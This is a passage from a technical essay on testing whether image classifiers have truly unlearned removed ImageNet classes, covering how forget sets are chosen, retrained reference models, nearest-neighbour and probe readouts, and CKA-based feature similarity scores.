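| Purse | (1, 3, 2) | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Teapot | (2, 1, 1) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Robin | (1, 1, 5) | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

With N = 2, the best-match rule removes the coffee mug and the backpack. The teapot and the purse remain, and they are similar enough to supply many of the same features. With N = 4, the rule removes them too, leaving only the robin. It therefore makes sense to add 35 more classes after matching each of the 65.

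The choice of rule can matter a lot. Ranking by average similarity puts the coffee mug class fourth, because it has little in common with backpacks. With N = 3, this rule would keep the one class that matches the downstream mugs almost perfectly. Anyone repeating the experiment should publish the list of removed classes as well as the value of N.

### Ranking with the original model's own features

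Ranking with the original model has an advantage over ranking by class names or a dictionary of categories, because the test concerns the features that classes share in the network, and these may not follow human categories. A network may group objects by texture, colour or typical background. The ranking also needs no extra training, only a pass over the images.

Choosing the classes this way ties the forget set to one model. A different architecture might produce a different top-100 list, and two unlearned models that forgot different lists aren't directly comparable. The simplest solution is to make the list once and use it for every model in the comparison.

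The ranking may not depend heavily on the model, though. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity Drives Productivity*, ranked ImageNet classes for a related purpose, which was to leave out the unhelpful ones and make training cheaper. Their method, label mapping, runs the downstream images through an ImageNet classifier and counts how often it predicts each class. If g(h(t)) is the class that the model predicts for downstream image t, the score of class i is

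s_i = the number of downstream images t with g(h(t)) = i.

They computed the scores with a small ResNet-18 and used them to choose training classes for the much larger ResNet-101. They also tried other small networks and found largely the same classes to be most relevant. Even using the ranking from a network with an ImageNet accuracy of only 40.77 percent, they could discard as many classes as with the ResNet-18's ranking. This evidence is for label mapping, not cosine similarity, but the two methods use much the same information.

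A more serious objection is that a similar class may not be a useful one. Jain and colleagues found that ImageNet's sorrel horse class was among the most helpful for CIFAR-10 overall, unsurprisingly, since CIFAR-10 has a horse class. But the same class also made a model more likely to mistake one picture of a dog for a horse. Cosine similarity ranks a class highly whether it helps or confuses the model. The only way to be sure that a chosen forget set matters is to retrain without it and measure the removal effect.

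### Removal effects on the three datasets

Kim and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 once for each forget set, leaving that set out, and measured its accuracy with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier on frozen features. The table shows each retrained model's accuracy in percent, with the removal effect in percentage points in brackets. The top-N rows use a different list of classes for each dataset, so each dataset has a different retrained model.

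| Classes removed | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.3 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
| 100 random | 77.3 (3.0) | 36.9 (6.5) | 82.0 (2.0) |
| 200 random | 77.9 (2.4) | 34.9 (8.5) | 81.2 (2.8) |
| 300 random | 75.5 (4.8) | 30.3 (13.1) | 79.8 (4.2) |
| Top 100 | 66.1 (14.2) | 23.9 (19.5) | 80.6 (3.4) |
| Top 200 | 63.3 (17.0) | 19.1 (24.3) | 78.2 (5.8) |
| Top 300 | 55.1 (25.2) | 14.0 (29.4) | 77.1 (6.9) |

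On Office-Home, removing 100 similar classes instead of 100 random ones raises the removal effect from 3.0 to 14.2 points. Removing those 100 similar classes also has almost three times the effect of removing 300 random ones, so the choice of classes matters far more than the number removed. Removing 200 random classes had a slightly smaller effect than removing 100, presumably because the larger draw happened to include fewer useful classes, which is another reason to distrust small differences in the random rows.

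Whether a removal effect is large enough to measure depends on how much the unlearned models vary. Kim and colleagues ran each method five times with 100 random classes. The uncertainty for SCAR was ±1.6 points on Office-Home and ±1.7 on DomainNet, and for SCRUB it was about ±1.4 on both. Since the removal effects were 3.0 and 2.0 points, a SCAR model could score close to the original or the retrained model largely by chance. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK varied less, by about half a point, so a gap of 3 points is measurable for them, though not very informative.

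If the variation is similar for the top-N lists, Office-Home and CUB can both show whether a method has forgotten the classes in any of those lists. Their removal effects are at least 14 points, more than eight times the uncertainty for SCAR. CUB is also usable with random classes, especially 300 of them, though the 6.5-point effect at N = 100 is conclusive only if a method's results are quite consistent. Office-Home with random classes is useful for little besides detecting damage.

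DomainNet is too insensitive in almost every row. Even when its top 100 classes are missing, a network loses only 3.4 points, so a model that had unlearned nothing would look close to a perfect match. At 300 classes the loss reaches 6.9 points, which might be enough to distinguish a steady method that forgets nothing from one that forgets completely, but probably not to identify partial forgetting.

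The features follow the same pattern. On CUB images, the CKA similarity between the original and retrained models falls from 0.82 with 100 random classes to 0.70 with the top 100. On DomainNet images, it falls only from 0.82 to 0.80. Kim and colleagues say that top-N selection ensures that no alternative classes with similar representations remain. That can't be right for DomainNet, where the selected classes seem nearly as replaceable as random ones.

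DomainNet's broad labels are a plausible explanation. A list of 100 classes can't include every ImageNet dog breed, let alone every relative of the other 125 classes. Broad categories are also easier to separate, since telling a dog from a piano requires far less specialised features than telling one sparrow from another, and a network can learn those simpler features from almost any large set of photographs. Kim and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

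### How much of the effect is about birds

CUB looks like the best dataset for the test, but part of its removal effect has little to do with birds. ImageNet has only 59 bird classes, so at least 41 of the top 100 classes for CUB, and at least 241 of the top 300, are not birds. The removal effect grows from 19.5 points at N = 100 to 29.4 at N = 300. If the top 100 already contain nearly all the birds, most of this increase must come from other classes, perhaps other animals and outdoor scenes.

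The random rows give a rough idea of how much a network loses by seeing fewer pictures. Removing 100 random classes, only about six of which are birds, lowers the CUB score by 6.5 points. About 13 of the 19.5 points lost at top-100 therefore seem to come from choosing bird-like classes.

An unlearned model may score above the retrained model because it keeps some of the general benefit of training on all 1,000 classes, even if it keeps little that is specific to birds. That fails the privacy standard, but it matters less to an owner who only wants the model to be bad at recognising birds. For that owner, the top-100 list is probably a better test than the top 300, because a larger share of its removal effect comes from birds.

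The features are still of some use whichever list of classes the network loses. After losing its 300 most CUB-like classes, a network still identifies 14.0 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing among the 200 species.

### Experiments that delete classes before training

Research on transfer learning supports the idea that a few well-chosen classes matter much more than many random ones. Jain and colleagues trained 7,540 models, each on a random subset of the ImageNet classes, and tested how well each transferred to other datasets. They defined the influence of class C on a downstream image t as

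Infl[C → t] = E[ f(t; S) | C in S ] − E[ f(t; S) | C not in S ],

where S is the set of classes a model trained on, f(t; S) is the probability the transferred model gives to the correct label, and E is the average over models. A positive influence means that training on C tends to help with t. Averaging over thousands of random subsets gets round the redundancy problem, because in many of them most of a class's close relatives are missing too.

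The most helpful classes were usually the ones a person would pick. For CIFAR-10 they included the tailed frog and the sorrel horse, and for its bird class they included the ostrich and the bustard. When Jain and colleagues retrained without the most helpful classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell much further than when they removed the same number of random classes. This comes close to directly testing the reasoning behind top-N forgetting, except that the classes are chosen by measured influence instead of similarity. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with label mapping, where removing the top-ranked tenth of the classes clearly reduced downstream accuracy.

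When Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked classes instead, they could drop 80 percent of ImageNet's classes, or 800, without reducing a ResNet-101's accuracy on Oxford Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. For CIFAR-10, they could drop 40 percent. A forget set made up of the 800 classes would have a zero or even negative removal effect on Oxford Pets, so a test on that dataset could not detect whether a model had forgotten them.

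Classes with no obvious connection to a dataset can still be useful as a group. Jain and colleagues also trained models only on hand-picked relevant classes. On Birdsnap, another dataset of bird species, accuracy was 26.7 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for a model trained on all of ImageNet. On a dataset of car models, it was 21.7 percent, compared with 39.6 percent. On Oxford Pets, however, the hand-picked classes gave higher accuracy, 87.2 percent compared with 83.4 percent. ImageNet covers cats and dogs so thoroughly that including the other classes seems to reduce accuracy.

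### When removing classes improves transfer

A removal effect can also be negative. Jain and colleagues found that some classes, such as bookshop and jigsaw puzzle, made transfer to CIFAR-10 worse. They removed the most harmful classes for each of 11 downstream datasets, retrained, and tested a new classifier on the frozen features. Accuracy improved on ten of the datasets. These are some of the results, in percent.

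| Downstream dataset | All of ImageNet | Harmful classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 83.41 | 87.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16 | 83.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.37 | 61.46 |
| Birdsnap | 38.42 | 39.19 |
| Flowers | 82.92 | 82.89 |

The right-hand column slightly overstates the gains, because it reports the best accuracy after trying several different numbers of removed classes. The gains on Oxford Pets and CIFAR-10 are still much larger than the variation between runs, which was about half a point.

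When the removal effect is negative, successful unlearning should raise downstream accuracy. If a retrained model scores 4 points above the original, a model that properly forgot the harmful classes should also gain about 4 points. An evaluator who assumed that forgetting always lowers accuracy would misread this gain as a failure to forget.

Mixed forget sets are harder to interpret. If half of the removed classes help and half hurt, the two effects may cancel, leaving a removal effect near zero even though the features have changed substantially. Accuracy alone would not show this change, but comparing the features directly might.

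Jain and colleagues also measured the influence of single training images. The most helpful were often leaks, meaning ImageNet pictures that also appear in the CIFAR-10 test set. If a forget set contains copies of downstream test images, the evaluation partly measures memory of those pictures, so it is sensible to check for duplicates before running the test.

### Starting from a fixed forget set

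Kim and colleagues start from a downstream dataset and choose classes to match it. That works for comparing methods, but a model owner with a real unlearning request already knows which classes must be forgotten and has to find a dataset that depends on them. CUB is the obvious choice for birds, but there may be no suitable labelled dataset for a less common subject.

The owner could use label mapping to screen the candidate datasets, by running each one through the original model and counting how many images it assigns to the classes to be forgotten. On CUB, a large share should fall into the bird classes, while on a furniture dataset almost none would. This takes minutes, whereas retraining takes days. A high count doesn't guarantee a large removal effect, because similar classes may remain in the retain set. The owner still has to measure the effect once the retrained model is ready.

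## Training the reference model that never saw the classes

An evaluator needs the retrained model because the same score can mean success or failure, depending on which classes the unlearned model was meant to forget. Suppose an unlearned model identifies 37 percent of CUB images correctly. If it was meant to forget 100 random ImageNet classes, that score almost equals the retrained model's 36.9 percent. If it was meant to forget the 100 classes most like CUB's, the retrained model scores 23.9 percent, so 37 percent is about 13 points too high.

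Looking for a low score doesn't work either, because even the retrained model's features separate many of the classes it never trained on. For example, Lee and colleagues searched for the images with features most similar to those of a Rottweiler photograph, one of their forgotten classes. The closest match was another Rottweiler for both the original and the retrained model. The second closest was a black-and-tan coonhound for the original model and a Labrador retriever for the retrained one.

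### The recipe and its cost

The retrained model should differ from the original only in its training data. Kim and colleagues start both from random weights and train them for 182 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 256 images. They use stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls in steps. Lee and colleagues give the same settings.

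The reference model trains for the same number of epochs as the original but gets fewer weight updates, because removing classes shortens each epoch. Removing 100 classes shortens each epoch by a tenth and reduces the updates from about 911,000 to about 820,000. Removing 300 reduces them to about 640,000. Part of the removal effect could therefore come from less training.

The reference model that Lee and colleagues used for the 100 most CUB-like classes scored 22.8 percent on CUB, 20 points below the original model. On Office-Home, a dataset unrelated to the forgotten classes, it scored 80.5 percent, compared with the original's 80.3. Its features had not become worse in general, so the loss on CUB must come mostly from the missing classes.

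Kim and colleagues took 4,667 minutes to retrain one reference model on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. That was five times as long as the slowest unlearning method other than fine-tuning, and almost 190 times as long as the fastest. Their full comparison needed twelve reference models, one for each forget set, or roughly five weeks of computing on one card.

Anyone who has the retrained model no longer needs the unlearned one for that request. The test is therefore most useful for comparing unlearning methods. A model owner can then apply the best method to other requests without retraining.

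### How much references vary

Although the two studies share two authors and each retrained a ResNet-50 without 100 random ImageNet classes, their reference models differ more than one might expect. The values below are percentages, except the removal effects, which are in percentage points.

| | Kim and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original, held-out images of forgotten classes | 76.1 | 76.1 |
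| Original, retain set | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| Retrained, retain set | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| Retrained, held-out images of retained classes | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Retrained, Office-Home | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| Retrained, CUB | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| Removal effect, Office-Home | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Removal effect, CUB | 6.5 | 2.1 |

The two references differ by 4 points on CUB, which is larger than one of the removal effects and more than half of the other. An unlearned model that scored 40.9 percent would match one reference exactly, but by the other reference it would have kept more than half of what it should have lost.

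Different class draws probably don't explain the discrepancy between the two papers. Neither paper lists the classes it drew, but the original model gets 76.1 percent of the held-out images of the forgotten classes right in both, which suggests that the draw was the same. Some ImageNet classes are much harder than others, so two different draws would usually differ noticeably in average difficulty.

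Measurement error explains some of the gap. The CUB score comes from a fifth of the images, about 2,360, so its standard error is about one point at this level of accuracy. The two papers also seem to share the reference model for the 100 most CUB-like classes, because the accuracies on the retained classes match to the last digit Kim and colleagues report. But that model's accuracy on CUB is 23.9 percent in one paper and 22.8 percent in the other. Errors of this size could explain the whole difference on Office-Home, but probably not the 4-point difference on CUB.

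A difference in training is more likely. One random-100 reference fits the retain set 4 points worse than the original, and the other more than 4 points better. Different random seeds are unlikely to produce an 8.5-point gap on more than a million images. The papers probably differ in a setting they don't report, perhaps the data augmentation or the timing of the learning-rate steps.

Kim and colleagues report an uncertainty of only ±0.27 points over five runs for their reference model's CUB score. This probably doesn't measure the variation between retrained models, because the same table gives ±0.20 for the reference's accuracy on the forgotten classes, which should be zero in every run, and ±0.20 for its similarity to itself, which is 100 percent by definition.

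The original model's score needs checking too. Lee and colleagues report 72.7 percent on DomainNet-126, 10 points below their retrained model, while Kim and colleagues report 84.0. The lower figure is almost certainly an error, because the model unlearned by pseudo-labelling scored 83.7 percent and its features were nearly identical to the original's, with a CKA of 0.96 on held-out images of the forgotten classes.

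An evaluator should therefore train several references with different seeds and publish their range along with the list of removed classes. Random forgetting also needs several class draws, since one draw may include more birds than another. Three draws with three seeds each would take about four weeks on one card. A top-N list is fixed, so it needs only new seeds, and three of them would take ten days. If there is only enough computing for one set, it is better to train the top-N references, because an error of a few points matters much less when the removal effect is around 20 points.

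### References that have already seen the classes

Starting from random weights guarantees that the reference model never saw the forgotten classes. Many newer networks start from weights pretrained on a larger dataset, which may include those classes, so this guarantee no longer holds.

Both studies also tested Swin-T, a small vision transformer, which is a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They started the original and the retrained Swin-T from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, then trained each for 30 epochs on ImageNet-1K, the original with the forget set and the retrained model without it. ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 categories, and ImageNet-1K is a subset of it. Neither paper mentions removing the forgotten classes from the earlier training, so the retrained model, which serves as the reference, has almost certainly trained on the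 labeled photographs it is supposed never to have seen.

Thirty epochs of training without those classes are unlikely to undo this. The reference is in effect a model unlearned by fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues used that method on Swin-T for up to 40 epochs, the model still classified 63.4 percent of the forget set correctly. Their ResNet-50 classified 9.9 percent correctly.

Lee and colleagues report that the original and retrained Swin-T models both score 74.39 percent on CUB. The removal effect is zero, so a model that had forgotten nothing would get a perfect result on that dataset. The effect is 0.7 points on Office-Home and −0.2 on DomainNet-126. The earlier training may not be the only reason the effects are so small, since removing 100 random classes changed the CUB score by only 2.1 points even for their ResNet-50. Removing the 100 most CUB-like classes would be a more informative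 test, but both papers tested Swin-T only with random ones.

A clean reference model would have to start from random weights or be pretrained again without the forgotten classes. Pretraining again takes a lot of compute, but if the reference starts from the existing pretrained weights, the comparison only measures what the last 30 epochs contributed.

In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) start their transformers from ImageNet weights, train them on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, and then remove 3,000 individual images. If the owner has to delete only those images, the reference model can legitimately keep its ImageNet training.

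Transformers retrained without 3,000 CIFAR-10 images still classified between 86 and 94 percent of those images correctly, while a ResNet-18 got between 50 and 63 percent right. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. The transformers' advantage largely disappeared on CIFAR-100, which is harder.

*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme case. It also tested unlearning on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, using a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and training only a classifier head. Le, Peng and colleagues retrained only the head for the reference, so both models have the same feature extractor and the removal effect is zero on every dataset. This reference can be used to compare outputs but not to test transfer.

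### Whether the features have to match

Kim and colleagues treat the retrained model's features as the ideal. They expect a successfully unlearned model to have features more similar to the retrained model's than to the original's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can unlearn successfully without reproducing the retrained model's internal features.

The case for matching a retrained reference model follows from Golatkar and colleagues' definition of forgetting. But that definition concerns the distribution of models that retraining might produce, and Kim and colleagues compare features with only one retrained model. The ten models that Yong and colleagues retrained had similarities of only about 0.78 to 0.84 with one another, so we should not expect even a perfectly unlearned model to reach 1.

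The condition that the unlearned model be closer to the retrained model than to the original is harder to justify. The unlearned model starts from the original's weights, while the retrained model is trained from scratch. Le and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100 and found a similarity of only 0.78 between the original and retrained models on images of the retained classes, although both had trained on those classes. Removing one class in a hundred can hardly explain this, so most of the difference must come from the separate training runs. A method that left the retained classes' features unchanged would have a similarity of 1 to the original and 0.78 to the retrained model. It would fail the condition on those images, even though leaving their features unchanged is not a fault.

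On CIFAR-10 the retrained model is a more useful target. Le and colleagues found a similarity of 0.26 between the original and retrained models on the forget set, far below the range Yong and colleagues found among retrained models. The set-ups differ somewhat, but a gap this large is probably due to the missing class.

Zhao and colleagues base their conclusion on two transformers trained on CIFAR-100. They compared the original, unlearned and retrained models layer by layer. The early layers were very similar in all three, and the later ones differed more. The unlearned models were not necessarily closer to the retrained model than the original was, but they could still do well on ToW, the paper's main score. Much like AGL, ToW multiplies together how closely a model matches the retrained model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test images. With Swin-T, the best method scored 0.98 and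 the original model scored 0.67.

This shows that a model can match the retrained model's outputs while computing them differently, but not that its features are free of the forgotten data, because ToW measures only outputs. The head distillation of Jeon and colleagues also did very well on outputs without changing the features at all.

A further limitation is that the forget sets contained individual images, not whole classes. The retrained Swin-T still classified about 70 percent of these images correctly, so there was little reason to expect its features for those classes to change.

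Zhao and colleagues are right that two networks can lack the same knowledge and organise the rest differently. For a transfer test, it matters more whether a new classifier can recover more from the unlearned model than from retrained ones. Feature similarity is also useful evidence if the evaluator compares it with the range among several retrained models. A model outside that range hasn't necessarily kept anything it should have lost, but it differs from what retraining would produce, which matters to an owner who needs to meet the privacy standard.

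### Working without a retrained model

Kim and colleagues suggest that, when there is no retrained model, the similarity between the unlearned and original models could indicate how much the unlearned model has forgotten. This works best as a one-sided check. If the CKA is exactly 1, the two sets of features differ at most by a shift, a rotation and a change of scale, so a new linear head can do as well on the unlearned features as on the original ones.

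A lower similarity to the original model can reflect either forgetting or damage. On held-out images of the 100 random forgotten classes, Lee and colleagues found a similarity of 0.86 between the original and retrained models. Random labelling scored 0.03 and SalUn 0.09, but their accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 9.6 and 39.8 percent. The right amount of change also depends on the forget set, and can't be known without retraining. For the 100 most CUB-like classes, the retrained model's similarity to the original was 0.79.

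Le and colleagues try to deal with damage by measuring the retained classes separately. Their Representation Unlearning Score (RUS) has two versions. Let F be the similarity of the unlearned model's features to another model's on the forget set, and R the same similarity on the retain set. If the other model is the original, F should be low and R high, and the score is the harmonic mean of 1 − F and R:

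RUS(original) = 2(1 − F)R / ((1 − F) + R).

If the other model is the retrained one, both similarities should be high:

RUS(retrained) = 2FR / (F + R).

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a method can't make up for ruined retained features by greatly changing the forgotten ones.

They developed the score together with an unlearning method, POUR, which relies on neural collapse. If the features of the forgotten class u all point along its weight vector w_u, a projection can remove that direction from any feature vector z:

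Pz = z − w_u (w_u · z) / ‖w_u‖².

The forgotten class's features shrink almost to zero, and the retained classes all get roughly equal scores. The retained class means stay evenly spread, with the cosine between any two changing from −1/(C − 1) to −1/(C − 2) for C original classes. POUR-P only adds this projection after the extractor, so anyone who takes the extractor without the projection gets the original features. POUR-D trains the extractor itself to produce the projected features on forget-set images.

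These are some of the scores for a ResNet-18 after the removal of one CIFAR-10 class.

| Model | RUS(original) | RUS(retrained) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Retrained | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| POUR-D | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random labelling | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Le and colleagues see a similar trend in the two versions, but the results differ considerably. POUR-D beats fine-tuning when the comparison is with the original model (first column) but does much worse than fine-tuning when it is with the retrained model (second column). POUR-D even scores slightly above the retrained model in the first column, but in the second it barely beats a model that has unlearned nothing. Gradient ascent scores nearly as well as fine-tuning in the first column and worse than the model that has unlearned nothing in the second.

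RUS(original) measures how far the forgotten images have moved, but not where. POUR moves them towards zero, while retrained models tend to place them near similar classes, such as automobiles among the trucks. That probably explains why the similarity to the retrained model's features on the forget set was only 0.31 for POUR-D's features, compared with 0.26 for the original model's.

The version that uses a retrained model also has problems. On CIFAR-100, the untouched original scored 0.68 and POUR-D scored 0.65, and no method in the comparison beat the original. When separate training runs differ this much, comparing against a single reference can favour a model that has forgotten nothing.

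RUS(original) would be especially misleading for ImageNet with random classes. The retrained model's similarity to the original is 0.86 on the forgotten classes, so 1 − F is 0.14. Even if R were 1, the retrained model would score only about 0.24, and a method could easily beat it by changing the features more than retraining without those classes does.

An owner who can't train a full-size reference model could train two smaller networks from scratch, one with the classes and one without. The difference between their scores on the downstream dataset would show whether that dataset depends on the forgotten classes at all, though the scores would not give an exact target for the larger model.

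## Reading the features on the downstream dataset and scoring them

Kim and colleagues use two measurements to compare the features of the original, unlearned and retrained models on a downstream dataset. The accuracy of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) shows how well the features separate the downstream classes, and CKA shows how closely the arrangement of the images resembles the retrained model's. They multiply the two to get a score from 0 to 1, but a model that has unlearned nothing can score 0.81.

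### Nearest neighbours on frozen features

The k-NN procedure involves no training.

1. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the head.
2. Run every downstream image through the extractor and keep the feature vector from the last pooling layer.
3. Split the images at random, with 80 percent as labelled examples and 20 percent for testing.
4. For each test image, find the five labelled examples at the smallest cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
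5. Predict the most common label among the five. If two labels tie, choose the one with the lower class number.

On CUB this gives about 9,430 labelled examples and 2,360 test images, or roughly 47 and 12 per species. The evaluator should use the same split for every model, so that differences in accuracy come only from the features.

Suppose a model was meant to forget the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to the classes in Office-Home, and one of the test images shows a mug. The table lists invented neighbours for that image, nearest first, with letters to identify individual images.

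| | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Mug A | Mug B | Bucket A |
| 2nd | Mug B | Mug A | Mug B |
| 3rd | Mug C | Kettle A | Bucket B |
| 4th | Kettle A | Mug C | Kettle A |
| 5th | Mug D | Bucket A | Bucket C |
| Prediction | Mug (4 of 5) | Mug (3 of 5) | Bucket (3 of 5) |

The unlearned model classifies the mug correctly while the retrained model classifies it as a bucket, which is a sign of incomplete forgetting. A single image proves little, since the retrained model still classifies 66 percent of Office-Home correctly. Kim and colleagues show a real example for a model unlearned by pseudo-labelling, where the model's five neighbours resembled those of the original model more than those of the retrained model.

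### Other ways to read the features

The evaluator could replace k-NN with a simpler rule or a more powerful one.

| Readout | What the evaluator fits | What it can detect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | Nothing | Classes whose images lie near others of the same class, in one group or several | Misses distinctions that depend on small variations in the features |
| Nearest class mean | One average vector per class | Classes that form a single compact group | Does badly when a class splits into several groups |
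| Linear probe | One weight per feature and class | Any distinction that a weighted sum of features can make, including faint ones | Needs training and tuning |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight in the network | How good a starting point the network is | Slow, and changes the features under test |

Nearest class mean averages the features of each class's labelled examples and gives a test image the label of the closest average. Le and colleagues prove that this rule approaches the best possible one when the class means are evenly spaced and every class forms a tight, round cluster. Downstream classes rarely meet these conditions. For example, Office-Home's mugs include both photographs and clip art, which may form separate groups, and their average could lie close to neither. k-NN can still label a mug correctly in this case if a few similar mugs are nearby.

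A linear probe for CUB has 409,800 parameters to fit: 200 × 2,048 weights and 200 constants. It can give a large weight to a feature that varies only slightly, and so recover a distinction that hardly affects the distances k-NN uses. If an unlearned model does as badly as the retrained one on k-NN, the evaluator should try a linear probe before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

Full fine-tuning is closest to what many users do with a network, but it trains the extractor on the downstream classes. With enough labelled bird photographs, the original and retrained models may both recognise birds well. The removal effect then shrinks, and the test loses sensitivity. A linear probe has the same problem to a lesser degree.

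Comparing every model with the retrained one removes part of the problem, because both use the same downstream labels. But those labels could still help one model more than the other.

### Control tasks for probes

Research on language models has a way to estimate how much a probe learns from its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the features of ELMo, a language model. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Since the tags had nothing to do with grammar, a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which tag. They define

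selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra tenth of a point on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could do nearly as well on meaningless tags. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

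Ranking features by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which ones look better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 versus 31.4 points). A half-point accuracy gap between an unlearned and a retrained model could likewise come from how easily a probe memorises labels with each set of features.

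Random labels need to be adapted for images. If every photograph got its own random label, any probe would score at chance on the test photographs, because none of them appeared in training. The labels have to be assigned to something that recurs in both training and test data, as words do. An evaluator could assign the 200 CUB species at random to ten made-up groups and compare the probe's score with its score on ten real groups of related species. A probe that does much better on the real groups is using similarities already present in the features.

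*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control for probes that predict from a language model's internal states whether it will succeed at a task. Success rates differ by position in the text, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control. A similar control for birds could shuffle the species labels among all the sparrow photographs. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn to recognise sparrows but not to distinguish sparrow species, so the difference in accuracy between it and the original probe would show how much the features reveal about individual species.

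*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being too unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and for having a pure memoriser as their ideal solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task depends on the features as well as the probe, since it fell substantially when the features came from a random model instead of a trained one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, low selectivity leaves it unclear what a probe has used. For unlearning, a control task is useful for choosing a probe, but it can't replace the retrained model.

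### Encoders trained without labels

Many feature extractors never had a classifier head. Contrastive learning (a training method, unrelated to the unlearning method CU) trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of one picture and different features to different pictures. CLIP does something similar with pictures and their captions. These encoders have no original class accuracy, so forget accuracy and AGL are undefined until someone adds a head.

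Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment Calibration*, study unlearning in such encoders. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning can be applied by using the contrastive training objective in place of the classification error, but random labelling can't, since there are no labels to replace. The researchers measure accuracy by training a linear probe on a labelled version of the training set, and they compare the results with those of a retrained encoder.

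They also consider how a person who asked for the deletion could check it without a retrained encoder. Their forgetting score is the average similarity between the features of two altered copies of a forget-set image before unlearning, minus the same average afterwards. A positive score suggests forgetting, because the copies' features have become less similar.

The score is too noisy for a data owner with only a few images. Wang and colleagues retrained an encoder without 4,500 random CIFAR-10 images, which is perfect unlearning by definition. The score averaged 0.025 over those images, with a standard deviation of 0.081. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, nearly four in ten images would have a negative score, which would wrongly suggest that retraining had strengthened the encoder's memorization of them. With the same mean and standard deviation, an owner would need about 40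 images for the average score to be likely to differ clearly from zero.

The downstream k-NN test needs no changes to work on these encoders, because it doesn't use a head. It still requires the retrained encoder, and training one on a web-sized collection takes far more compute than training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### Comparing features with CKA

CKA compares two models' features directly, without using labels. Take n images and let X be a matrix with one row per image and one column per feature of the first model. Y is the same for the second model, which may have a different number of features. Subtract from each column its mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear form as

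CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the two models have identical features, then Y = X and the formula becomes ‖XᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖XᵀX‖) = 1.

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of the features of every pair of images in the first model, and YYᵀ contains the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two matrices, so it is high when the same pairs of images have similar features in both models. Rotating all of a model's features together or multiplying them by one constant doesn't change CKA.

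For example, suppose a model gives four images these features:

- White mug (1, 1)
- Black mug (1, −1)
- White kettle (−1, 1)
- Black kettle (−1, −1)

The first number separates mugs from kettles and the second separates white from black. A second model has only the colour feature, with values 1, −1, 1 and −1, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √32 ≈ 5.66, ‖YᵀY‖ = 4 and ‖YᵀX‖² = 16. This gives CKA = 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71. The second model has lost half of what the first one represented, and the score falls noticeably.

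Now suppose that the first model's mug feature is ten times smaller, with values of 0.1 and −0.1. CKA rises above 0.999, although a linear probe could still tell mugs from kettles perfectly using the first model's features and not at all using the second's. CKA depends mostly on the features that vary most. Kornblith and colleagues intended this property. They found that networks trained from different random starts agree on their largest patterns of variation. They also proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to any two sets of features when each set has at least as many independent features as there are images.

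A very high CKA with the retrained model therefore doesn't rule out faint traces of the forgotten class in the unlearned model's features. On CUB, the small markings that distinguish species could be among the features that barely affect CKA.

Kim and colleagues print a different formula. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for linear features is ‖YᵀX‖² / (n − 1)². With K and L as the two models' dot-product matrices, the standard and printed versions are

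standard: HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)),

printed: HSIC(K, L)² / (HSIC(K, K)² × HSIC(L, L)²).

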